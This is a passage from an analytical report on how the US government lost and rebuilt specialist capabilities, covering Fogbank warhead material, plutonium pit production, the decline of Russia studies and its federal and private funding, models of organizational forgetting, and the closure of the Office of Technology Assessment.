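Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76 submarine warhead. The people who made it could not keep in practice, as treaty inspectors could while waiting for a new treaty, because the government closed their plant around the end of the Cold War. When the government wanted Fogbank again in 2000, it had few records of the process and almost none of the original staff. It did not make usable material until 2008.

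The government will not say what Fogbank is or what it does in the warhead. Its published accounts explain how it regained the ability to make the material, but they differ on how much had been forgotten.

### Closing the plant and needing it again

Y-12, a weapons complex in Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1980s. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, Y-12 closed the production building after completing the last W76 in 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons program, dates the decision to close it to the early 1990s. Either way, the decision was reasonable, since nobody had yet planned to refurbish the old warheads.

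The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, which ended the development of untested new designs. In January 1996, the Energy Department began a program to make existing warheads last another 20 to 30 years. Work on the W76, a warhead the Navy carries on Trident missiles, began in 2000.

NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank would be difficult. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit published that March, found that the agency had listed the material among the program's highest risks and had a sensible plan for dealing with it. It would:

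- build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process;
- practice in the meantime in a small pilot plant, the only part of the old works still standing;
- develop a substitute that was easier to make.

NNSA carried out none of this as planned. The new plant was due to start work in March 2005 but started about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing plant at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and NNSA imposed stricter ones late in the project. The manager of the W76 program could not settle the dispute because the builders did not report to him.

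The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved its money to other warheads. NNSA paid for more work there in 2004, and the staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. But they did less of this work than NNSA had intended.

NNSA dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000 partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment described the assumption that "we did it before so we can do it again" as often wrong. NNSA's better reasons were that the Navy wanted a material that had been through nuclear tests and that computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way.

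In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority for all its laboratories and factories in an effort called "Code Blue", which failed. The first refurbished warhead was delayed until September 2008, and the Navy had to replace aging parts in its old warheads while it waited.

### The missing impurity

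GAO's public report does not explain what was wrong with the batches. The War Zone quotes and summarizes an explanation that the Los Alamos laboratory, which designs the W76's nuclear components, published in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. Most of the people who had run the old process were gone, so staff reconstructed it from historical records. In the new plant, the reconstructed process produced Fogbank purer than the original.

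The warhead needed the less pure version because the old material's performance had depended on an impurity. The original makers had apparently not known this, so they had no reason to write it down. Once the laboratories understood the problem, they changed the process to bring the impurity back.

Retired workers could have shown their successors how to run the equipment and what a good batch looked like, but they might not have solved the problem, because they did not know about the impurity. If production had continued, the right amount of it would probably have stayed in the product without anyone having to understand it.

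### How much had anyone forgotten?

GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture" Fogbank. NNSA denied this in August 2009, in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had never lost the recipe and had met the usual difficulties of starting up production of a complex material, which retirements had made worse. NNSA had enough records to rebuild a process, but the process in those records did not produce usable Fogbank.

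The audit and the Los Alamos article also suggest different causes for the delay. GAO blamed management and pointed out that the new plant and the first warhead were both about a year late. Los Alamos described a technical problem. The dates support GAO's explanation. The plant started work in about March 2006, and NNSA says it has produced Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years, as NNSA had originally allowed. If the plant had opened on time, the impurity might have caused little or no delay.

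Popular accounts overstate the loss. Mother Jones (2009) wrote that officials realized in 2007 that they couldn't produce Fogbank, and that recovering the ability caused a "yearlong, $69 million delay". NNSA had known since 2000 that it lacked the knowledge, the people and the plant. The $69 million figure comes from GAO, but only $22 million of it went to fixing production. Another $23 million went to work on the substitute, which NNSA restarted in 2007, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby. The total excludes the cost of building the new Fogbank plant and was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected to spend on refurbishing the W76.

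Some critics also blamed Fogbank for further delays in 2009. NNSA said the material was no longer holding up deliveries. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, the weapons expert Jeffrey Lewis was also very skeptical of the critics' claim. NNSA delivered the last refurbished W76 in 2018.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* recalls that, in the political debate over new weapons, people cited the loss of Fogbank as evidence that refurbishment could not work in the long run and that the country needed newly designed warheads. The group, which hopes for eventual disarmament, concluded from the Los Alamos article that refurbishment could work and that NNSA only had to give Fogbank enough attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise read GAO's audit as evidence of bad management rather than of a flaw in the refurbishment program.

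### Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had argued in 1995 that a country could lose this kind of knowledge. They summarized their research for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Their longer academic journal article became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

Their argument begins with the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, then store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how. People pass on tacit knowledge by showing others what to do and letting them practice. It fades when people stop using it, and it can die out if nobody new learns it.

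MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to the common view. They accepted that explicit knowledge, such as the physics in textbooks, would remain, but thought the tacit knowledge might be gone after a long enough break, perhaps two generations (an illustrative figure, not one calculated from a model of forgetting). A country that wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent them, because old plans and surviving parts would not be enough to copy from. They also thought it quite plausible that much of this knowledge could be lost by accident.

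They had three kinds of evidence. The first was the wartime project at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought designing the bomb would be too easy and advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join. But the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The second was a set of interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some with up to a million lines of code, did not replace human judgment. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast.

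The third was the spread of the bomb to other countries. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Stalin gave top priority to copying it, but Soviet scientists took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also began by trying to copy the American bomb, which several of its scientists had worked on, and also took longer than the Americans had.

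MacKenzie and Spinardi did not consider this evidence conclusive. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the four years it took cannot be attributed to missing skill alone. They conceded that later programs can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, that useful skills can come from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon.

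Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information. They are generally thought to have succeeded on paper, which suggests design depends less on apprenticeship than the interviews imply. But the physicists never had to manufacture anything, and NNSA's trouble with Fogbank was in manufacturing.

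Fogbank supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that records may not be enough, and production had stopped for less than 20 years, much less than two generations. It also shows how quickly a rich country can recover. NNSA still had its laboratories, a pilot plant and emergency money, and it spent much of the eight years building a factory. The impurity is an odd example of tacit knowledge because apparently nobody had known about it, and it is now explicit knowledge that the next generation can read about.

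*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats lost skill as one part of a wider change. It argues that lasting disarmament would mean "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, including its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

### Plutonium pits

NNSA has had far more trouble restarting production of pits, the plutonium cores of thermonuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made up to 2,000 pits a year until safety and environmental problems stopped production in 1989. Between then and 2015, the United States made 29 pits for its arsenal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* (2015).

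NNSA now plans to make pits at two sites. It is removing contaminated equipment from a working plutonium building at Los Alamos to make room for new machines, and it is building a much larger plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The targets have changed repeatedly, as the table shows. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service and three newer reports: GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026); Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*; and Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*.

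| Target | Source |
|---|---|
| Defense law for fiscal 2015: a rate of 80 pits a year, held for 90 days in 2027 | Congressional Research Service |
| NNSA plan since 2018: 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River | Liang |
| NNSA strategy, April 2024: 30 a year at Los Alamos by December 2028 | GAO |
| NNSA memo, February 2026: 60 a year at Los Alamos by the end of 2028, with the ability to reach 100 | Liang |
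| Energy Secretary, April 2026: 100 pits during this administration and 80 a year by 2030 | Salem |

The law also required at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. In October 2025 an NNSA spokesman told The Washington Times (2025) that he could not say whether Los Alamos had met the requirement, because the answer was classified. Los Alamos has almost certainly missed the 2026 requirement. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress in April 2026 that the laboratory had "just begun" production, and the 2024 strategy set a target of 30 a year by the end of 2028.

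NNSA first expected the main building of the Savannah River plant to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. By February 2026, GAO was reporting a cost of more than $22 billion and completion in September 2035 or later. In October, NNSA set the official figure at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). As of April, NNSA still had no cost estimate for the whole pit program that met GAO's standards.

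Some of these problems come from a shortage of skilled people. The Savannah River project has had trouble hiring qualified design engineers. It also needs a separate training center where workers can practice without plutonium. NNSA once expected the center to cost $370 million, but the estimate passed $2 billion after the agency decided to copy the real plant's equipment closely. NNSA dropped some of those requirements in August 2025, which cut the cost significantly.

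But lost knowledge is probably not the main reason for the overruns. The new building NNSA is putting up at Y-12 is for uranium work that the site already does, yet it is six years late and 57 percent over its original budget. GAO blames much of that on the contractor's poor management. NNSA would probably have struggled to build a large plutonium plant even if Rocky Flats had closed only the year before.

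It is also unclear how urgently the country needs new pits. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) cite a recent study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon. Like earlier studies, it found that the plutonium in American warheads is aging slowly and that this does not call their present performance into question. Spaulding and Asplund accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight to speed up the program. If they are right about the plutonium, the government has time to relearn pit production carefully.

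NNSA is also restarting other lapsed production. In 2020 a GAO official told Congress that new warheads would need explosives, including some that NNSA had not made at scale since 1993. In November 2026 the agency announced that it had regained the ability to make another specialized weapons material after a 20-year gap, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026).

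### Why weak advice is harder to notice

The problem with Fogbank was obvious to NNSA because the batches were unusable, the first warhead was a year late, and auditors could add up the cost. If the State Department loses its experts on nuclear testing, it can still write a negotiating position on the subject. But no laboratory can check that position against a specification, and the officials who read it may not know enough to see what is missing.

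GAO's 2009 audit describes a failure closer to policy work, in the refurbishment of the B61 bomb. NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a new plastic because the old one did not work under all the conditions the military had set in the 1960s. The military no longer used the bomb in some of those conditions. The military should have reviewed the requirement in 2001 and 2002, but it took two more years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary and another two to change it.

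The Air Force officer overseeing the B61 work also lacked the technical expertise the job required. He did not warn his superiors about serious problems with the testing, and the Air Force did not object to the missing tests until NNSA had finished most of its testing. NNSA could see that its new plastic had failed, but nobody had noticed that the reason for making it was out of date.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also argued that nuclear tests had shown weapons designers, and everyone else, how good the designers' judgment was, and that many designers were nervous about working without testing. Arms control advisers have never had such a test of their judgment, because a well-drafted treaty can fail if the other side cheats or the Senate objects, and a President can get a good agreement despite poor advice.

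Fogbank is more useful for understanding what records preserve than for estimating how long arms control expertise takes to rebuild. The negotiating files that Congress has required since 1994 can help a new negotiator a great deal, but, like the Fogbank records, they contain only what people at the time knew and thought worth writing down. The time needed to remake Fogbank is a poor guide because NNSA had to match a fixed product for a customer with a deadline. Negotiators have to adapt to a new opponent and new weapons, so they don't need to recreate the old process exactly. Gottemoeller's team could also draw on people who had carried out START I for years.

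## Fewer Russia specialists and outside nuclear policy researchers

The government relies largely on universities to train its Russia specialists, so no single decision could end that expertise the way closing a plant ended Fogbank production. The expertise shrank after 1991 because students, university departments and funders turned to other subjects. Counts of language students go back to the Cold War, but counts of doctorates and university posts begin only in 2009. The public evidence on analysts inside the government is mostly officials' recollections.

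### Students of Russian

College enrollments in Russian courses peaked at nearly 44,500 in 1990, according to The Conversation's *Fewer U.S. college students are studying a foreign language*. They had dropped below 25,000 by 1995, and were 20,353 in 2016 and 17,598 in 2021. The 2021 figure is 60 percent below the peak and about 1,500 above the 1958 figure.

The end of the Cold War explains the early part of this decline better than the recent part. The number of students taking Russian fell by more than 40 percent in the five years around the Soviet collapse. More recently, fewer American students have been studying foreign languages in general. According to SRAS's *Survey of Enrollments in Russian Language Classes, 2025*, Russian enrollments fell by about 13 percent between 2016 and 2021, compared with an average of nearly 17 percent for all languages.

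### Doctorates and university posts

Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 prompted many complaints that the United States no longer understood Russia. RealClearWorld's *The Slow Death of Russian, Eurasian Studies* (2014) warned that deep knowledge of the country was declining rapidly. It attributed this mainly to a lack of jobs and money for young scholars who wanted to study the region.

Few figures supported the complaints, so the field's professional association, the Association for Slavic, East European, and Eurasian Studies (ASEEES), commissioned a survey. For *The State of Russian Studies in the United States*, Gerber (2015) received replies from 36 of the 44 universities he approached, including most or all of the leading ones. The table shows how many professors worked on Russia, and how many doctorates the universities had awarded in about five years for theses at least a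 quarter of which was about Russia.

| Field | Tenured and tenure-track faculty | Doctorates since 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slavic languages and literature | 161 | 127 |
| History | 69 | 66 |
| Political science | 50 | 35 |
| Anthropology | 15 | 15 |
| Economics | 12 | 4 |
| Sociology | 12 | 5 |
| Geography | 5 | 2 |

Gerber thought the field was still strong in many respects but saw a crisis in the social sciences. Together, the leading universities were producing about seven political scientists and about one economist a year who specialized in Russia. Harvard and Berkeley, which respondents rated as the best places to train, both had fewer Russia specialists in political science than before. Among the social scientists Gerber surveyed, 80 percent said doctoral students in their field had become less interested in Russia.

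Nobody had made the same count in 1990, so the survey cannot be used to measure how far the field had declined since the Cold War. Gerber and Zaslavsky repeated the survey for *The State of Russian Studies in the United States* (2023), comparing 2017–2022 with 2009–2014. In the later period, universities admitted fewer doctoral students interested in Russia and had fewer professors who studied it. Scholars also made fewer and shorter research trips there and gave fewer briefings to policymakers.

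Other measures had held steady, including grant funding, articles in peer-reviewed disciplinary journals and joint work with Russian scholars. The authors were somewhat surprised that the field had not declined more, given the pandemic and the growing hostility between the two governments.

### Analysts in government

For his first survey, Gerber also interviewed nine people in Washington, some of them current or former officials and others from think tanks, foundations and professional networks. The officials agreed that the supply of Russia specialists from the best university programs, which had usually supplied the Foreign Service and the intelligence agencies, dropped fairly quickly after the Cold War. One senior official said that "nobody with any real ambition and chops" had gone into the subject since the early 1990s, though Gerber took this as deliberate exaggeration.

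The officials worried most about the shortage of specialists in their twenties. They saw even larger gaps in knowledge of Russia's neighbors, including Ukraine, Belarus and the countries of Central Asia.

The think tank staff and academics were less alarmed. They agreed there were probably fewer young specialists than before, but had not noticed any decline in quality. The new specialists had a wider range of research methods, and many were native speakers of Russian who had come to the United States to study.

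This evidence is thin. None of the officials gave Gerber a count of analysts, and he wondered whether the crisis over Ukraine had affected their memories. The New START delegation included many Russian speakers, which partly supports the more relaxed view, but a fluent speaker has not necessarily studied how the Russian government makes decisions. Whatever the number of specialists was in 2015, the State Department's layoffs and retirements since 2025 have probably reduced it.

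### Why the gap appears late

Gerber's interviews suggest that the shortage developed after 1991, when many officials and members of the public assumed that Russia would eventually become a friend, and ambitious students who wanted foreign policy careers chose China, the Middle East or South Asia instead. Several interviewees thought that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led still more students to make that choice.

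University hiring was changing too, partly for reasons unrelated to Russia. Political science departments increasingly wanted people trained in formal theory and statistics rather than experts on one region. A university's Russia center could offer fellowships and invite speakers, but the departments did the hiring, so a retiring Russia specialist might have no successor. With fewer Russia specialists on the faculty, universities could offer fewer courses on Russia and supervise fewer theses about it.

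The job market then discouraged the next group of students. In 2015, only one in four Slavic specialists and one in three historians who had earned doctorates since 2010 held a tenured or tenure-track job. Some had just graduated and would find posts later, as almost 80 percent of the historians from the previous decade had. But students deciding whether to spend six or seven years on a doctorate would have seen how few recent graduates had such jobs. Many of those who did qualify later moved on to other subjects.

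The government can overlook such a shortage for a long time because people trained during the Cold War still fill the senior jobs. A student who turned 18 in 1991 was 41 when Russia annexed Crimea, about the age when someone might run an office or help lead a delegation. The people in their twenties whom officials found so scarce in 2015 are now mostly in their thirties and nearing those jobs.

Russia studies lost students and professors even though nobody closed an agency dedicated to the field. This supports the view that a lull can cause much of the loss of expertise by itself, although the changes in political science and the general decline in language study make it hard to measure how much the lull contributed.

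### Would more specialists have made better forecasts?

Specialists have a poor record of predicting the biggest events in their field. Gerber and Zaslavsky acknowledge that US-based experts largely failed to anticipate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Few Western specialists foresaw the Soviet collapse, although it came the year after Russian enrollments peaked. Several people Gerber interviewed in 2015 thought that Washington had overvalued Soviet expertise in the 1980s, and that specialists trained then had been "spoiled" and were mistaking a return to normal for a crisis.

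The failure in 1991 is the stronger evidence that a large field does not guarantee good forecasts, because the field then had plenty of students and decades of federal support. The failure in 2022 came after a long decline, so it is weak evidence of how a larger field would have done.

Predicting a sudden event is only one use of expertise, and an unusually difficult one. Negotiators also need colleagues who can work out which Russian ministry is objecting to a clause, or whether the Russian and English texts of a treaty mean the same thing. Specialists can do this well without having foreseen a war. Having more of them would probably have improved this kind of work more than the government's forecasts.

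### Losing access to Russia

The invasion made Russia much harder to study. Gerber and Zaslavsky report that Americans could no longer travel there for research or collect reliable historical and social data, and that many Russian scholars had fled. In their survey from December 2022 and early January 2023, 89 percent of researchers said the war had been very bad for research on Russia in their discipline. Younger scholars suffered most because they had not yet built up sources and contacts.

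Some researchers adapted by working with Russian colleagues in exile or by starting projects on Ukraine and other countries in the region. The loss is still serious for people who might later deal with the Russian government. American inspectors have not visited Russian bases since 2020, so officials have lost much of their direct contact with the country at the same time as scholars.

The war also reduced enrollments in Russian classes. In September 2022, leading departments in North America and Europe reported that first-year enrollments had fallen by 30 to 50 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *Student interest in studying Russian slumps as Ukrainian surges* (2022). Gerber and Zaslavsky found a drop of about 7 percent that fall, but they counted students in all years at American universities. Enrollments in Ukrainian more than doubled. Some of the researchers Gerber and Zaslavsky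 surveyed hoped that the war would eventually attract students to studying Russia too, as the 1973 oil crisis had attracted them to Arabic.

### Title VIII and Title VI

Two federal programs pay for much of the training. Title VIII, a State Department program, funds research on Russia and its neighbors and the study of their languages. Title VI, an Education Department program that Congress created in 1958, funds university centers that study regions of the world and fellowships for students of less common languages. Gerber found that Columbia's and Harvard's centers had large endowments, but that almost every other Russia program relied heavily on federal money.

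The government cut Title VIII completely in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. By mid-2015 it had restored the program at half its previous funding. Three Russia centers had also lost their main Title VI grants in the latest competition.

Much larger cuts came in 2025. That spring, the Education Department disbanded the office that ran Title VI, and in September it ended all 228 grants. It told the universities that the programs were "inconsistent with Administration priorities" and did not advance American interests or values. According to *Funding for International Education Terminated*, by NAICU, an association of private colleges, the department moved the $86 million to historically Black colleges and universities.

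Magdó (2026) adds up the losses for Russian, East European and Eurasian studies in *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES*. Fourteen centers would normally have awarded about 220 fellowships a year, worth around $4 million, and 13 lost more than $3.3 million in grants for their own work. Magdó helps run one of these centers, at the University of Pittsburgh, and is defending the program. She reports that 80 centers and programs appealed and the department sent them all the same refusal.

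Some universities used their own money and leftover grants to save students' fellowships, but they could not cover everything. The University of North Carolina announced plans to close its six regional studies centers, including the Slavic one, but agreed to reconsider after receiving more than 400 pages of letters supporting them.

Congress restored the Title VI money in January 2026 and required the Education Department to employ enough people to run the program. The Education and State Departments then replaced the usual competition with a new program, Centers Aligned with Areas of National Need, and offered $70 million in grants, according to NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants*. Universities had 25 days to apply. Russian would have to compete with more widely taught languages, since the Education Department includes Spanish and Portuguese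 among its examples.

On 25 September, five days before the fiscal year ended, the White House moved to take back almost all of this money. It used a "pocket rescission", a request to cancel funds made so late in the fiscal year that they may expire before Congress acts (Blake, 2026, *How Trump's Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed*). The White House called the spending in its $810 million package wasteful and harmful. Fanta Aw, who heads an association of international educators, replied that the programs had trained speakers of Urdu and Farsi after the 2001 attacks and helped the country respond to the war in Ukraine.

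Four days later, GAO ruled that the administration had to spend the $810 million (News From The States, *Congressional watchdog says Trump administration can’t defy lawmakers to revoke $810M*, 2026). GAO had already called the method illegal (Spitalniak, *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback*, 2026). But on 30 September the awards appeared to be on hold, and it was unclear whether applicants would receive anything, according to the *Newsroom* of JNCL-NCLIS, a group that lobbies for language teaching.

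Title VIII has been less badly hit. The Kennan Institute was a large center for research on Russia and its neighbors, then part of the Wilson Center in Washington. It suspended its Title VIII grants (Wilson Center, *Kennan Institute Title VIII-Supported Short-Term Grant*), and by May 2025 it had "effectively closed", according to a letter from ASEEES (2025) to its members. The institute has since reopened as an independent think tank, according to the Wilson Center.

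In February 2026, graduate students could again get Title VIII scholarships for Russian and other languages of the region, according to University of Michigan CREES's *Title VIII Funding is Now Available* (2026). The scholarships had been especially useful to students who had lost other funding, according to the announcement. Three months earlier, ASEEES had started its own emergency fund because cuts had left graduate students unable to do fieldwork, Park (2025) told members in *Announcing the Next Generation Emergency Research Support Fund*.

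A funding cut can do lasting harm even if Congress reverses it within a year. A language program that dismisses its only teacher of Azeri or Ukrainian cannot easily resume the next year, and a student who needed a fellowship may already have chosen another career.

### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

Private foundations support researchers who study nuclear policy outside government. These researchers can criticize official plans, and some later join the government, as Rose Gottemoeller did after working at the Carnegie Endowment. Many of their organizations depend on a few donors. The Arms Control Association accepts no money from the US government and relies almost entirely on foundations and individual supporters.

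In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest donors, announced that it would leave. According to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, the foundation gave about $100 million between 2015 and 2020 and made 52 final grants worth about $30 million over the next three years. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that its nuclear program always had a time limit, and that a review had concluded the program would not reach its ambitious goals in time.

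Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why the foundation had not simply chosen more achievable goals.

Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's private funding range from about a third to more than half:

- Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put it at about $15 million of $47 million a year, using data for 2014 to 2020.
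- Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, cited an index that gave MacArthur 54 percent of $51.9 million in 2018.
- Longview also cited an estimate by MacArthur's evaluators of 45 percent of an $81 million field.

Toma's figure is probably the best guide to a normal year, because it fits MacArthur's own total of about $100 million over six years. The 2018 figure implies $28 million in one year, perhaps because the index counted large multi-year grants in full in the year MacArthur awarded them. The evaluators' higher total suggests that they defined the field more broadly.

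Toma, who had worked in peace and security philanthropy for more than 15 years, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She expected Longview's new nuclear program to give around $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of only about $5 million after 2023. But she worried that some organizations had few other large donors, and that small project grants would not replace MacArthur's flexible, multiyear support.

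### What replaced MacArthur's money

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, is now the field's largest private funder. In April 2025 it brought Longview and other donors together in a group with up to $10.2 million to spend (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The group chose its first 12 projects in January 2026 and gave them $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026).

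On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced $8.2 million of its own grants (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026). Nearly $3 million of that is also counted in the group's total, so the two announcements together came to about $10.7 million. MacArthur alone used to give about $15 million a year. The comparison is rough, because these donors make other grants too and Carnegie was already a major funder before MacArthur left.

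Some of the new money supports skills that the government has been losing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology will study how to verify whether a satellite carries a nuclear warhead, and VERTIC, a London research center, will estimate how much material China has for weapons. Carnegie is also paying for unofficial talks between American and Russian experts and for a fellowship that brings young people into the field. But the group's awards fund specific projects, and organizations also have to pay their staff between projects.

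These figures cover only funding, so they do not show whether Toma's brain drain happened. MacArthur's evaluation found that many of the field's core organizations had made progress finding new donors, though it also judged that the program had ended at a sensitive moment. The group's first call drew nearly 500 applications from around the world, about 40 for every project it could support. At least for now, the field seems shorter of money than of people who want to do the work.

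## Which capabilities are slowest to rebuild

Working relationships with foreign officials and a career path that keeps specialists have been the hardest to recover, partly because no government can create either by order. Negotiating experience and manufacturing skill have been less hard to recover, but have still taken longer than restoring legal mandates and restaffing offices, which governments have done within about two years.

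### How fast organizations forget

Economists have tried to measure how quickly factories lose what they have learned. Their standard model treats an organization's experience as a stock that shrinks by a fixed proportion each month unless new work adds to it:

experience this month = λ × experience last month + new experience

Lambda (λ) is the fraction of the stock of experience that survives from one month to the next. In a factory, new experience means the units that workers have just produced. If λ is 0.95 and production stops, 54 percent of the stock (0.95¹²) remains after a year and about 5 percent after five years.

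Under the same equation, steady work brings the stock to the level where each month's addition equals each month's loss. At λ = 0.95, that level is 20 times the monthly addition. An organization that cuts its work to a fifth therefore eventually falls to a fifth of its old stock. After five years it would still have about 24 percent, compared with 5 percent if it had stopped altogether.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this model to the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. In 1990 they estimated λ at about 0.75, which would leave a shipyard with only 3 percent of its accumulated knowledge after a year without work.

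Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found slower forgetting at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. The labor needed for each plane fell until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then air travel slumped, Lockheed cut production, and later planes took more hours. Labor per plane peaked again in 1980, when Lockheed was increasing production and had to train people. Benkard blamed layoffs and turnover. Lockheed often could not rehire the workers it had laid off, and under its union contract a single opening could move up to ten people into new jobs.

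Benkard estimated λ at 0.96, so 61 percent of the experience would survive a year's halt. Given the study's estimate of how fast the workforce learned, the first plane after the halt would take roughly 40 percent more labor than the last one before it.

Later studies found less forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and concluded that the shipyards forgot far more slowly than earlier studies had reported, and perhaps not at all. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a similar argument about aircraft by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival, and knew what disrupted an assembly line. Workers went on strike, parts ran short, and airlines asked for parts from unfinished planes to repair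 grounded ones. Once the three allowed for these disruptions, forgetting explained much less of Lockheed's rising costs. They had no direct data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so they have not disproved Benkard's result, but his estimate of 0.96 probably overstates how fast Lockheed forgot.

### Why factory figures may not fit policy work

An arms control bureau is more like a professional firm than an assembly line. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no loss of knowledge. But that firm kept getting projects, while the State Department's strategic negotiators went years without a major negotiation.

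After the 2005 merger, the most experienced people in the State Department's new bureau left much faster than its staff as a whole. If the bureau had gone on losing 12 percent of its civil servants a year, about half of them would still have been there after five years. But 19 of the 24 office directors and special representatives left in four years, which is equivalent to keeping about 97 percent of them each month, close to Benkard's rate for Lockheed. An average for the whole bureau would hide this difference.

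The model also fits the New START talks badly. Before those talks, the last detailed American arms treaty with Russia was START II, signed in January 1993. At Benkard's rate, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the negotiating experience would have remained by January 2009, yet Gottemoeller's team still produced a treaty. A model that counted only treaties negotiated would leave out what her inspectors had learned by carrying out START I.

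Factories also make nearly the same product repeatedly, yet Benkard found that only about 70 percent of the work overlapped between two versions of the same airliner. A treaty that included China would probably differ from New START much more than those two versions differed from each other.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in the same decade as ACDA and later rebuilt part of it. OTA had advised lawmakers on science and technology since the early 1970s and had produced about 750 studies and other papers. It closed on 29 September 1995 with a full-time staff of 143, according to an OTA notice (1996).

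The case against OTA resembled the case against ACDA. Critics said OTA worked too slowly, leaned left and duplicated other agencies' work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Senator Jesse Helms complained in 1988 that OTA was obsessed with discrediting President Reagan's missile defense plan. Representative Ron Packard, whose subcommittee proposed ending OTA's funding, praised its "good, solid professionals" and said they could do the same work at other agencies.

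ACDA's specialists moved to the State Department together, but Congress made no such arrangement for the analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA's supporters proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and about a third less money, but the plan did not become law.

GAO began to fill the gap in 2002 with a trial study of biometric technology for border control. The study had a budget of up to $500,000 and took advice from 35 outside experts. Over the next 17 years GAO completed only 16 technology assessments. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it created a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people. *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO’s Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* (Graves and Lips, 2021) reports that the team had more than 100 by April 2021. GAO had staffed a dedicated office in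 about two years, after Congress had gone 24 years without one. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, some still under way.

The new team lacks OTA's independence. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set OTA's policies. GAO's team works inside an audit agency of more than 3,000 people. Graves and Lips supported the team but worried that GAO's clearance procedures would hold back experimental work, and proposed giving the team its own budget line.

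The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed decades ago, but Congress never repealed the law that created it and could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the final spending law included nothing.

### Britain's trade negotiators

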